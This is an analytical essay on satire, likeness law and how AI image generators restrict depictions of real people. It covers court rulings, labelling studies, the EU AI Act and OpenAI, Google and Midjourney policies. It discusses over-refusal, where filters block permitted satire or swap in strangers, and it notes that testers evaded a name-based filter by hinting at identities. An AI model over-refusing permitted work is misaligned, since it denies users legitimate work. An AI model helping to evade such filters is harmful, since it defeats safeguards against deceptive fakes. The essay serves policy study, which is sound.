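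The judges accepted that the cartoons repeated regrettable stereotypes about women in power. Portugal's government had argued that protecting such drawings would help perpetuate discrimination. Voorhoof (2022), in *European Court of Human Rights: Patrício Monteiro Telo de Abreu v. Portugal*, describes the case as on the borderline between permissible satire and unlawful sexist hate speech. A realistic nude of E.G. would probably have fallen on the unlawful side, because it would have had none of the exaggeration the court relied on and would have exposed only her.

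The court does not accept every insult as satire. In May 2026 it ruled against a man named Miladze, who had posted a video full of aggressive, sexually explicit abuse of officials. The judges saw "no political or social satire" in it, according to Brussels Signal's *European Court of Human Rights rules vulgar online insults against officials fall outside free speech* (2026). Miladze had opened with a warning about obscene language, but the judges gave it little weight because the platform's algorithm could still show the video to children who had not looked for it. In the Portuguese case, by contrast, the court had criticised the national judges for assuming, without checking how many people read it, that a blog reaches a wide public.

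### Insulting a head of state

Some countries give their rulers special protection from insult. France did so until 2013. In August 2008, as President Nicolas Sarkozy was about to pass through Laval, an activist named Hervé Eon waved a small placard reading "Casse toi pov'con", roughly "Get lost, you sad prick". Sarkozy had said exactly this to a farmer who refused to shake his hand. Prosecutors charged Eon with insulting the president, an offence dating from 1881, and a court gave him a suspended fine of €30. Truth was not a defence to the charge, and French courts had accepted since 1965 that a caricature or photomontage could amount to the offence.

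In *Case of Eon v. France* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found that France had violated Hervé Eon's freedom of expression by convicting him of insulting its president. Eon had turned the president's own words against him, which the judges classed as irreverent satire, and they feared that even a token criminal penalty would discourage others from such satire. They did not decide whether the offence itself was compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. France abolished the offence that August, according to the Council of Europe's *Eon v. France*.

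Section 103 of Germany's criminal code made it a crime to insult a foreign head of state, but prosecutors could act only if the foreign government asked and the German government agreed. In March 2016 the comedian Jan Böhmermann read a poem on public television that accused Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, of, among other things, sex with animals. He introduced the poem as an example of abuse that German law would not permit. Turkey asked for a prosecution, and Chancellor Angela Merkel agreed but announced that her government would abolish the section. Prosecutors dropped the case that October, and the repeal took effect at the start of 2018.

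Böhmermann did less well in the civil courts. Judges in Hamburg let him repeat the lines about Erdoğan's politics but banned 18 of the poem's 24 lines, mostly the sexual ones. His introduction was a kind of label, since it told viewers not to take the abuse at face value, and nobody thought he was reporting facts. The judges banned those lines anyway, because German law also protects people from degrading statements that no one believes.

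Elsewhere, people still go to prison under these laws. Thailand punishes insults to the king with three to fifteen years in prison for each offence. In 2023 a Thai court sentenced a man to two years for selling calendars with pictures of yellow rubber ducks, which it took as mockery of the monarch. In Turkey, insulting the president carries a sentence of one to four years. In a 2021 case involving a caricature of Erdoğan in women's clothing, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey should bring this law into line with the European Convention on Human Rights.

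A state can also punish insults to officials without a special offence. Russia used public order law against a man who spat on a picture of Vladimir Putin. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Karuyev v. Russia* (2022), the Russian government relied on cases about people who had thrown excrement at others, and the man replied that a photograph is not a person. The court found a violation.

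A developer that offers one model worldwide has to decide how to handle such laws. Applying the strictest of them to everyone would in effect let the Thai authorities control what a student in Ohio could draw, but ignoring them could expose the developer's local staff and users to prosecution. Switching from a realistic image to a cartoon solves many problems elsewhere, but it does not help where people can be prosecuted over a rubber duck.

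Facebook faced a similar choice in August 2020, when Thailand demanded that it block a group of about a million people who discussed the monarchy. Facebook blocked the group inside Thailand, kept it open to everyone else and said it would challenge the order in court. This is probably the best available approach for image generators too. It limits the restriction to the country that made the law, and a company can refuse to restrict anything until it receives a binding order. The user also needs to know the reason for a restriction. Someone in Bangkok who posts a cartoon of the king is in far more danger than the company whose model generated it, so a warning that the image could lead to prosecution there helps that person more than an unexplained refusal.

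### One joke in three forms

Traditional caricature is recognizable by its style. A viewer who sees a president with an enormous chin knows, even before getting the joke, that no camera recorded the scene. A photorealistic fake lacks that signal, so the viewer needs some other cue that it is a joke. Comparing several forms of the same joke helps show how much this matters in US law. Suppose a president who promised to work day and night is asleep at the desk, while an aide whispers into the phone that the president is in a meeting.

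**As a cartoon**, the joke easily passes the *Falwell* test. No reasonable person would take a drawing as proof that this nap happened, so the president could not win damages for it, however humiliating it was.

**A realistic video with a label** probably passes too, but that depends almost entirely on the label. Hustler could rely on a story that no one would believe, whereas politicians do sometimes fall asleep at work. If the word "parody" ran across the picture throughout, a reasonable viewer would have little doubt. A note in the caption is much weaker because it is lost when someone copies the video, as happened in 2024 to the parody of Kamala Harris at the centre of *Kohls v. Bonta*, a challenge to California's election deepfake laws.

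**A realistic video without a label** could easily pass for leaked footage. The president would still have to show that the video damaged their reputation and that whoever made it acted with actual malice. The maker knew the scene was invented, but could reply that they expected everyone to see the joke. The Texas court in *Isaacks* took that kind of reply seriously, asking whether the publisher knew, or recklessly ignored, that people could reasonably take the piece as fact. Under that test, a comedian who posts the video to an audience that knows their work could fairly make this defense, but someone who posts it under the heading "leaked this morning" could not.

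A small change could make the third version safe again. If the desk floated out to sea with the president still snoring, nobody would believe the video, even if it were photorealistic. A developer that blocks every realistic image of an official therefore blocks some satire that is as obvious as any cartoon. OpenAI's election rule, under which certain requests get cartoons, avoids deception but also rules out realistic jokes of this kind.

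The effect of realistic imagery also depends on who is depicted. Most viewers know how a president behaves, so they notice when a video exaggerates. Few people outside a town know anything about its councillor, so a video of her snoring through a budget meeting might seem plausible to them. The courts expect her to tolerate as much satire as the president does, but people are more likely to mistake a realistic joke about her for news.

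### What viewers notice and what labels do

Few experiments have tested satirical deepfakes directly, so most of the evidence comes from studies of related material. One early study used a video close to satire, released by BuzzFeed in 2018, in which a fake Barack Obama, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele, insulted Donald Trump. Peele then appeared on screen and revealed the trick. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed different versions to 2,005 people in Britain and asked whether Obama had ever called Trump the name used in the video. About one in six thought he had. The reveal made little difference to that share but reduced uncertainty. Just over a third of those who saw a clip without the reveal were unsure, compared with just over a quarter of those who saw the whole video. Fakes in 2018 were much cruder than today's, so these figures may understate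 the problem.

A label's wording seems to affect how well it works. In *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods*, Garrett and Poulsen (2019) tested three labels on false political posts in two experiments, with 218 and 610 participants. The labels were a warning from fact-checkers, a warning from other users, and a note that the publisher described itself as a source of humour. The humour note reduced both belief and willingness to share, especially among people inclined to believe the post. The researchers found no evidence that the two warnings helped. People also resented the humour note less, perhaps because it explains the post without accusing anyone of lying.

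AI labels describe how someone made a picture, not whether it is a joke. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which more than 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union judged claims accompanied by images. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated images, as intended, but also in true claims with such images. When labels were in use, people also found false claims with ordinary, unlabelled photographs more credible.

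Both side effects are a problem for satire. A satirical video often makes a true point, such as that a president missed most of their briefings, and an AI label may lead viewers to doubt the point as well as the picture. Widespread labelling could also make an unlabelled copy of the joke more convincing, although the study did not test this. In an earlier experiment reviewed in the same work, all ten label designs tested persuaded people that AI had made or edited the content, but none changed how much people engaged with it. If this holds for satire, a labelled joke could still spread. Few studies have tested whether a label makes a joke less funny.

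Labels are least reliable when the picture shows something damaging. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments in which people watched a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Warnings helped somewhat, but many participants still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. A "parody" label may be enough for the image of the sleeping president, but it offers weaker protection to someone shown taking a bribe in a realistic video.

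### The EU's lighter label for satire

The European Union's AI Act relaxes its deepfake labelling rule for satire. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an "evidently" satirical, artistic or fictional work, the maker must still disclose this no later than when viewers first see it, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Ravia and Hammer (2026) point out in *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* that the amendments that postponed other parts of the act did not change this date. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher,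 according to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*.

In guidelines that are not legally binding, the European Commission (2026) interprets the article to mean that a deepfake must resemble something that exists or plausibly could, and must "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, and neither is a cartoon version of a historical photograph. The image of the president adrift at a desk would probably need no label under this article, and the cartoon of the nap certainly would not.

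A realistic image of the official napping is a deepfake, so it matters whether the satire is evident. The Commission tells makers to consider the work's style, where it appears and what the audience expects. It interprets the exception strictly. The ordinary labelling duty applies if viewers might be unsure whether the work is satire. A work that is both informative and creative counts as informative. Under the guidelines, a manipulated image that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock their policies qualifies for the lighter duty, but one that merely implies celebrities did things they never did does not.

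*Falwell* depends on what a reasonable person would think, while the European Commission considers everyone who can be expected to see the work, including children and elderly people. It says a deepfake may need a label even if it would fool only them. Makers do not have to consider strangers who might receive a copy later, so a comedian could post the clip of the sleeping president to subscribers with a small but clear notice in the opening seconds. This would comply with the article even if the clip later circulated without its opening.

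The EU's voluntary code of practice, *CoP Transparency of AI generated content* (2026), deals with copying more directly. For ordinary deepfake videos, signatories promise to show an "AI" label at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that screenshots and clips keep it. Satirical works are exempt from these placement rules. The exemption keeps the label from spoiling the joke, but it also means satire loses its label more easily than other deepfakes. Because the article covers only professional use, a teenager who makes the same video for fun has no duty to label it.

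### Satire as an excuse

Anyone can call a deception satire. A user can add the word "satirical" to a request for a fake arrest photo, and a campaign can say a picture was a joke after it has spread. If a model accepts the label, anyone can get around its rule against deception. Courts look at the finished work and where it appeared. Judge Loukis Loucaides, who dissented in the case of the Vienna painting, wrote that an image should be judged by its effect on the observer, not by what the artist meant to convey. The judges in Miladze's case and the drafters of the EU guidelines also expect satire to be recognisable.

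A model has to respond before the picture is published, which also makes the exemptions in likeness laws hard for it to apply. The user may not have decided where to post the picture, and someone else may move it later. Some developers see this as a reason to refuse all realistic pictures of officials. It could equally support allowing them and leaving platforms and courts to judge how they are used, since those bodies can at least see the context.

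A model can be more selective by checking whether the picture would still be recognizable as a joke without its caption, which doesn't require guessing the user's motives. If the picture itself is absurd, the model can produce it in any style. If only the caption reveals the joke, the model can add an exaggerated element, put a visible label in the frame or offer a cartoon. Refusing a photorealistic version is easier to justify when the scene shows a crime or an arrest, because a label may not undo the impression the picture makes.

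This approach has a drawback, because some of the best satire is deadpan and works by fooling people for a moment. The Dallas Observer's article would have been a worse joke with "parody" printed across the top. But a writer has a whole page to let readers catch on, and the newspaper won its case because its article contained clues that it was satire. There is no room for such clues in a single realistic image of a town councillor taking an envelope of cash.

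## What image and video companies allow

Companies that offer image or video generators have tried four kinds of rules for depicting real people: banning depictions, allowing them until the person objects (an opt-out rule), allowing them only after the person agrees (a consent rule), and restricting only the content, regardless of who is shown. OpenAI has tried the first three since 2023 and now combines parts of them. Google has moved from a partial ban to limits on content.

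### Banning real people

When OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in October 2023, it tried to block images of all public figures. OpenAI said such images could spread false information and raised ethical questions about consent and misrepresentation. The concern about false information applies only to images someone might believe, but the concern about consent can apply to any image the person has not agreed to, which may be why the ban included obvious fantasy.

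The rewriting that turned Kim Jong-un into "a political leader" also applied to dead people. When a test prompt asked for Nelson Mandela, South Africa's first black president, in the suit of the superhero Black Panther, ChatGPT substituted "a well-respected elderly black politician". Mandela had died almost ten years earlier. The same rewriting would turn a cartoon of the president asleep at work into one of a stranger in a suit, which would no longer comment on anyone.

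By January 2024, OpenAI said its safeguard declined requests for images of any real person, including candidates. OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before that year's US election. The figure is better evidence of demand for pictures of politicians than of how much deception the ban prevented, because OpenAI did not report how many of the requests were for cartoons, jokes or school projects. Supporters of a ban can still point to the number of possible fakes it stopped just before a vote.

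A ban is easy to explain, and it protects people who have never heard of the product. Nobody at the company has to decide whether a joke about one candidate is crueller than a joke about the other. But a ban blocks the sleeping-president cartoon, which courts protect, along with the fake arrest photo, which they have little reason to protect. Before launch, testers also found that they could still get recognisable public figures by hinting at who they were without naming them.

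Google set narrower restrictions in August 2024, when it used a new image model to restore Gemini's ability to generate people, which it had withdrawn earlier that year. According to Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again*, Google would not allow "photorealistic, identifiable individuals" or any images of children. As worded, the first restriction did not cover a cartoon of an adult politician, but it would have blocked an absurd photorealistic picture, such as one of the president floating out to sea at a desk.

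### What OpenAI changed in March 2025

OpenAI stopped blocking images of adult public figures when it built image generation into GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new system could draw many public figures from a name alone, and OpenAI applied the same safeguards to them as to people in photographs that users upload for editing.

OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic images of public figures under 18, whatever the picture showed. For adult public figures, it tried to block images that broke its rules on violence, hate, instructions for illegal activity, erotic content and "other areas". Public figures could also opt out of being depicted at all.

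These rules allowed the cartoon of the sleeping president but not the sexual image. It was less clear whether they allowed the arrest photo. Such a photo need not contain violence, sex or hatred, and the section on public figures did not mention deception, but OpenAI's general policies prohibited misleading people. OpenAI has since been more explicit, stating in its September 2026 safety report on ChatGPT Images 2.5 that convincing political deepfakes of real people violate its policies.

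OpenAI did not explain at length why education, history, satire and political speech needed the change, but its DALL·E 3 examples suggest that all of these uses can depend on who is in the picture. A history teacher illustrating a lesson about Mandela needs the picture to look like him, and a satirist depicting a sleeping president needs viewers to recognize which president it is.

### Jang's case for letting people decide

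Joanne Jang defended the new policy in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She argued that people who work at AI companies should not decide what everyone else may create. She wrote that after each launch, staff had discovered uses they had never imagined, including some that seemed obvious in hindsight. Broad restrictions feel safe, and the company rarely notices what is lost because it never sees the jokes that people were unable to make.

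Jang also said that staff often asked themselves whether anyone needs better memes if people can use the same memes to hurt others. She thought the question was unfair because people shouldn't have to justify small everyday pleasures against hypothetical worst cases. For offensive content, she wanted staff to separate their own discomfort from the likelihood of real harm. She made an exception for decisions involving minors, for which OpenAI chose the stricter option.

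Her argument is strong when applied to political jokes, because a company's employees could punish opinions they dislike as easily as the jurors Rehnquist worried about in *Falwell*. It is weaker as a defence of the opt-out, which gives the decision to the person depicted. If OpenAI's staff should not decide which jokes people can make about a president, it is hard to see why the president should, since the president has the strongest interest in stopping them.

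Even with an opt-out form, the staff still have to judge who is important. Jang wrote that anyone the models could depict would be able to opt out. A few months later, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) offered the form to "public figures". If the company enforces that wording, someone has to decide whether a councillor who fills in the form counts as a public figure.

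### Who would use an opt-out

An opt-out helps only those who know about it. When OpenAI released the image generator, the technology news site BGR complained that the company had not first announced the opt-out list or explained how to join it. A president has staff who can find the form and opt out at every other company that allows it, but the neighbour has no reason to look for the form until a picture is already circulating.

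The form would do little for the neighbour anyway, because it covers pictures made from a text prompt, while the danger to private people comes mostly from uploaded photographs. An opt-out that blocked those uploads would require the neighbour to give OpenAI a picture of their face, so that the company could recognise it in other people's photographs.

The opt-out may protect officials too much. The 2025 rules make no exception for satire and do not distinguish cartoons from realistic images. Read literally, they let a president block both, which is more control than US courts would give. An opt-out could also make a model treat parties unequally. If one candidate opted out and the other did not, users could mock only the second, even though the company had applied the same rule to both.

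Little public information exists about whether politicians have opted out. In April 2025, a short commentary from UTS (2025), an Australian university, remarked that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. OpenAI's published rules do not provide for telling users who has opted out, so a user who cannot get a picture of a senator may not know whether the senator opted out or a filter blocked the request by mistake.

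A narrower opt-out would avoid most of these problems. A company could let sitting officials and candidates block realistic depictions of themselves but not drawings, and could tell users when it refuses a prompt because someone has opted out. Voters would then know which politicians had opted out, and cartoonists could still draw them.

### Consent in Sora

OpenAI chose a stricter rule for Sora 2, the video and audio model it launched with an app on 30 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), users could not create videos of public figures from text, and the system would block real people in general unless they had agreed through a feature called "cameo". At first, OpenAI also restricted uploads that showed realistic people, so users could not get around these rules by uploading a photograph of someone.

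To make a cameo, users filmed themselves from several angles and recorded their voice. They then decided who else could put them in videos. OpenAI later renamed the feature "characters," and its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) described the controls that came with it. People could withdraw permission at any time and see every video that included them, including other users' unpublished drafts. They could also turn on stricter settings that limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations.

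For private people, this is the best of the four designs. The neighbour is protected without having to do anything, and can let a friend make a birthday video without giving strangers the same permission. The design also suits realistic video, where a fake can copy someone's voice and movements as well as their face.

The same controls block most satire when applied to officials. The president could make a cameo, let only friendly users use it, and turn on the setting that prevents embarrassing depictions. Supporters could then make videos of the president speaking to cheering crowds, but critics could not show the president asleep. An official who refused to make a cameo would be even better protected. OpenAI's consent rule had no exemption for satire like those in likeness laws.

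In March 2026 OpenAI relaxed the rule for private people. Users could upload photographs of family and friends to make videos, provided they confirmed that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter limits to these videos than to ones made with characters, and even stricter limits if the photograph showed children. The change made the feature more useful, but OpenAI now relied on the uploader's word instead of the subject's own permission, so someone who wanted to humiliate a neighbour could falsely confirm that the neighbour had consented.

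### The Martin Luther King Jr. videos

The consent rule ran into trouble within three weeks of Sora's launch, over realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr., who died in 1968. Some showed him stealing from a grocery store, fleeing from the police and acting out racial stereotypes. In others he said crude or racist things. After his estate complained, it and OpenAI jointly announced in mid-October 2025 that the company had blocked videos of him while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*.

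Sora users had also made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Malcolm X and Kurt Cobain. None of these four people could have recorded a cameo, and the launch document did not explain how the rule applied to the dead. A strict reading would have barred videos of all historical figures, but in practice users could depict them by default, so the dead had less protection than the living.

OpenAI let families opt out. It argued that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that their families should ultimately control how others use their likenesses. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reported that authorised representatives and estate owners could ask the company to stop the use of a person's likeness. King's daughter Bernice had publicly asked people to stop, as had Zelda Williams, daughter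 of the actor Robin Williams, another frequent subject.

There are good reasons to give families some control. The dead cannot reply to a fake, and US defamation law generally does not protect them. A video of King robbing a shop adds nothing to an argument about his politics, and it draws on a racist stereotype that his children have to live with. California already gives heirs rights over a public figure's likeness for 70 years after the person's death.

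But King was also a political leader, and people still argue about what he stood for. An estate's veto can block a respectful reconstruction of a speech as well as an insulting video. The problem would be worse with a president who died in office, because the family could stop videos about a government whose decisions the country was still debating, and there would be no election or later career to weigh against their wishes. OpenAI could have blocked the racist videos as harassment or hateful content without giving the estate control over every depiction, although its filters would then have had to recognise them.

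Living celebrities objected too. The system card describes a consent rule in force from the first day, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* reported that OpenAI first expected celebrities to opt out. According to the article, its chief executive, Sam Altman, changed this after the app filled with unwanted videos. The accounts may differ partly because OpenAI's filters let through videos that its written rule prohibited. OpenAI also promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints.

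In *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*, a writer for the music site Consequence sympathised with King's family but worried that Trump might complain that Sora treated him unfairly while threatening a company's data center deals. Some generators might then mock only Democrats, and the rest might refuse to show real people at all. This is speculation, but the policy itself creates the risk. Once a company accepts that public figures should control their own depictions, a president can stop unwelcome videos by asking, without making threats.

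OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, just under seven months after the app launched and about a month after it began allowing uploads of family and friends. Its consent design was therefore never in use during a US national election. OpenAI's general rules still include a weaker version of the idea.

### Limits on content only

Google's current rules for Gemini mostly do not depend on who is depicted. The undated *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list things the model should not produce: sexually explicit material, gratuitous violence, dangerous instructions, harmful factual errors, and bullying or "malicious attacks" on individuals. They do not mention officials, candidates, public figures or satire. Google says it also considers context, including whether an output is educational, documentary, artistic or scientific.

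This design does not need a list of names, so it covers a newly elected councillor immediately, just as it covers the president. It rightly treats sexual images of both in the same way, and it lets neither veto cartoons. It also works for people whose status is unclear, such as a crime victim whom the press has made famous.

The wording of content bans is much harder to apply to politics than to pornography. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits "the insulting of others" alongside harassment and bullying. Read literally, that would rule out most political caricature. Google revised the policy in December 2024 to allow exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific, artistic and journalistic uses, and for cases where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, Search Engine Journal reported. A cartoonist would probably qualify for the artistic exception, but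 Google decides whether it applies. European courts weigh benefit against harm in a similar way, but they publish their reasons and the losing side can appeal.

The design also gives private people too little protection. A realistic picture of a neighbour asleep at their desk contains no sex, violence or hatred, so a filter that checks only the image would not block it. The picture becomes harmful when someone sends it to the neighbour's employer. A content rule can prohibit that deception, but it can't be used to predict it.

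Google lets adults report images or videos that someone else made of them without their consent using the Gemini app. They must upload the file, sign in with a personal account and take a selfie to prove who they are. If Google upholds the complaint, it may restrict the creator's account. The process does not remove copies from the internet, and Google does not update people on the investigation's progress.

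The selfie requirement prevents a senator's office from sending in complaints about hundreds of cartoons, which limits the use of the complaint process for censorship. It also excludes anyone under 18 and anyone in a country where Google's verification does not work. The process can help only victims who have found the picture and suspect that Google's tools made it.

### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), its newest general rules, took effect on 20 November 2026. They prohibit using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or their voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They also prohibit harassment, defamation, impersonation and sexual images made without consent. They do not mention officials, public figures or satire. The more specific rules in the table come from older documents, and OpenAI's practice may have changed since.

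| | OpenAI | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting officials | No separate rule; the likeness rule for everyone applies (Nov 2026) | No separate rule in the app guidelines (undated) |
| Candidates | No separate rule on depicting them; no use of its tools for political campaigning (Nov 2026) | No separate rule in the app guidelines (undated) |
| Other public figures | May opt out (Mar and July 2025) | No separate rule in the app guidelines; adults may complain afterwards (undated) |
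| Private people | No likeness without consent if it could confuse authenticity (Nov 2026) | Protected from bullying and malicious attacks; adults may complain afterwards (undated) |
| Uploaded photos | Editing requires the explicit consent of the person shown (July 2025) | Users may edit them, but only if aged 18 or over (undated) |
| Minors | No sexualisation or shaming of their appearance (Nov 2026); no photorealistic images of public figures under 18 (Mar 2025) | No exploitation or sexualisation (undated) |
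| Satire | Not mentioned in the general rules (Nov 2026); named as a benefit of allowing public figures (Mar 2025) | Not mentioned, but artistic context counts (undated) |

OpenAI's likeness rule requires consent only where there is a risk of deception. A cartoon of the sleeping president needs no permission, because nobody could confuse it with a real photograph. The fake arrest photo does need permission, whether it shows the president, the challenger or the neighbour. This is close to the line courts have drawn between ridicule and false statements of fact. The rule does not settle whether a realistic video with a permanent "parody" label could still "confuse authenticity", or whether that depends on the first viewer or on someone who receives a cropped copy.

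Other OpenAI documents make the treatment of satire less certain. In its tests for ChatGPT Images 2.5, the company listed "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" alongside religious satire among the things its system should protect against. A fake image of someone napping at work would be both fabricated and compromising. OpenAI probably had more serious images in mind, but it did not define the phrase. Eighteen months earlier, it had presented satire as a benefit of depicting public figures.

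At Midjourney, another image company, what is allowed depends on the user's purpose. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, recorded Midjourney's community guidelines in May 2026 in *Election Influence and Misinformation Content Prohibition*. The guidelines forbid images made for political campaigns or to influence an election. They also forbid misleading people about an image's nature or source. ConductAtlas notes that Midjourney does not define "political campaigns" or "misinformation". A cartoon meant to persuade voters that the president is lazy could break the first rule even if it deceived nobody. Thomas Nast's cartoons of Boss Tweed, which Rehnquist praised in *Falwell*, would have risked breaking it too.

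Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, started with fewer restrictions. The Decoder suggested in 2025 that competition from xAI might have pushed OpenAI to loosen its own image rules. Commercial pressure may therefore explain part of the move away from bans, alongside the free-speech reasons OpenAI gave. It can also lead to tighter rules, as when Sora's problems with celebrities and estates led OpenAI to add restrictions.

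### Uploaded photographs

Rules on uploads matter more than rules on public figures for people whom a model can depict only from an uploaded photograph. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator, it did not let anyone edit a realistic photograph of a child, which protected children whose photographs were uploaded by strangers. Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* bars users under 18 from editing images, which mainly stops teenagers from altering pictures of each other.

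If the owner of a Google Photos library turns the feature on, Gemini can also generate new images of people who appear in it, using photographs that nobody uploaded for that purpose. In *Google Photos Now Makes AI Images From Your Library, Kids Included*, PhotoWorkout objects that the feature relies on the owner's consent alone, even though the relatives and friends pictured, including children, never gave theirs.

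OpenAI's 2025 guidance is nominally stricter, since it requires the explicit consent of anyone whose picture a user edits. The company usually cannot check this, so the rule works mainly as a ground for punishing users afterwards. Oddly, it also makes satire of minor officials harder than satire of the president. A user can request a cartoon of the president by name, without permission, but will probably have to upload a photograph of a town councillor, which requires her consent.

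The councillor in the Elvas case, E.G., would hardly have agreed to let the blogger upload her picture for the kind of cartoon that the European court later protected. A company could allow such cartoons by letting users turn a photograph of a local official into an obvious caricature without consent, while still requiring consent for realistic edits. But it would then have to find out whether the woman in the photograph is a councillor or the user's neighbour, the kind of judgment about status that OpenAI wanted to avoid.

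## How image systems enforce the rules, and what audits found

Software has to apply the company's rules in the few seconds between a request and a picture, without help from staff. It must work out who is in the picture, what the picture shows and whether anyone could mistake it for a photograph. OpenAI has described how its system does this and measured how many forbidden pictures each stage catches. Outside researchers have tested several companies' tools, but they can see much less of how those tools work internally.

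### One request, step by step

A user might upload a photograph of a town councillor and ask ChatGPT for a realistic picture of police arresting her. OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) lists the checks that such a request has to pass.

Before the image model receives anything, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) checks whether the wording of the request breaks a rule. In Images 2.5, the version that followed in September, a language model makes this decision. The word "arrest" is acceptable on its own, so the check also has to consider whether the request calls for a realistic style and includes a real person.

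Next, the system examines the photograph with a "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to apply its content policies to both text and pictures. In Images 2.5, OpenAI added a combined analysis of the photograph and the request, meant to catch malicious edits even when each part may be harmless on its own. The portrait could come from the town's website and an arrest scene could illustrate a crime novel, but combining them could produce false evidence against a real woman.

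If the request passes, the model makes the picture. Images 2.0 has an instant mode and a thinking mode, which reasons about the request first and can search the web. OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones, so the user might get an arrest scene with an invented woman. Finally, the safety reasoning model checks the finished picture and withholds it if it breaks a rule.

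To measure what each check contributes, OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures of all kinds, including violent and sexual ones. It let the instant mode make the pictures, and an automated grader judged each one ten times. By consensus, 685 pictures broke the rules. OpenAI's figures show which of them its checks would have stopped:

- Both the prompt check and the image check would have caught 469.
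- The image check alone would have caught another 129.
- The prompt check alone would have caught another 60.
- Neither would have caught the remaining 27.

A prompt check can use the name that the user typed, but it can only predict what the picture will look like. An image check can detect that the result looks like a news photo. However, a woman shown between two police officers could be an actress unless something besides the image identifies her.

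In thinking mode, 6.7 percent of pictures broke the rules, compared with 22 percent in instant mode. However, the checks would have missed one in eight of the violations in thinking mode and only one in 25 in instant mode, perhaps because the violations that remained in thinking mode were subtler. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so in both modes slightly under 1 percent of attempts ended with a forbidden picture that the checks would have let through.

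In these figures, a picture also counts as safe if the system replaced the president with a stranger, which defeats the purpose of a satirical request just as DALL·E 3's rewriting did.

### What extra refusals cost

Each additional check can also refuse something that the rules allow. In 2025 tests of GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI found that refusals by the chat model reduced violations but increased over-refusal, and the size of that increase depended on the prompts. In the table, a perfect score is 1, and each arrow shows the effect of letting the chat model refuse as well.

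| Test prompts | Kept within the rules | Avoided over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers' attempts, all subjects | 0.955 → 0.971 | 0.941 → 0.856 |
| Outside testers' attempts, violent, abusive or hateful images | 0.914 → 0.952 | 0.917 → 0.795 |
| Machine-written attempts, all subjects | 0.969 → 0.975 | 0.899 → 0.830 |
| Prompts modelled on real-world use | 0.929 → 0.932 | 0.996 → 0.993 |

The second row is the most relevant to political satire because it includes bullying. In that category, the chat model's refusals cut violations from 8.6 to 4.8 percent, but the system then wrongly refused about one in five permitted requests.

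The system broke the rules more often on prompts modelled on real-world use than on the testers' deliberate attacks. OpenAI had drawn the real-world prompts from across its safety categories, so they were probably riskier than typical requests.

OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to tell bullying from self-deprecating humour, and said it was more permissive in such cases than it had been with DALL·E. It also warned that some abuse is apparent only to the person it targets.

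A company can be stricter about some kinds of images than others. If it wrongly allows a cartoon of an arrest, hardly anyone will be deceived, but a realistic version could spread as news. It would make sense to accept much more over-refusal for realistic pictures of damaging events than for drawings.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has moved in this direction, because neither of its 2026 system cards gives an over-refusal rate. The newer system may show fewer forbidden pictures because it judges requests better, or because it refuses more of the legitimate ones.

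### The political results for Images 2.5

Images 2.5 comes in two versions, called Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI tested both with prompts designed to break its rules and compared them with Images 2.0. For the category it calls "political", the outcomes were:

| System | Safe image | Unsafe image, blocked | Unsafe image, shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% |
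| Images 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% |

The results suggest that Sunburst, Flare and Images 2.0 all rarely break OpenAI's political rules on these prompts, but they don't show that Sunburst is safer than the others. Sunburst's rate of unsafe pictures in the last column is a third of Images 2.0's, but the percentages fit a set of 282 prompts on which Sunburst let through one unsafe picture, Flare two and Images 2.0 three. OpenAI's own statistical test found no significant difference between them.

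The results are also a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI wrote the prompts to cause violations, so the share it blocked does not show how often a teacher or a cartoonist would be refused. The results are not a reliable guide to deliberate misuse either, because the prompts were fixed in advance and people who want to deceive can adapt.

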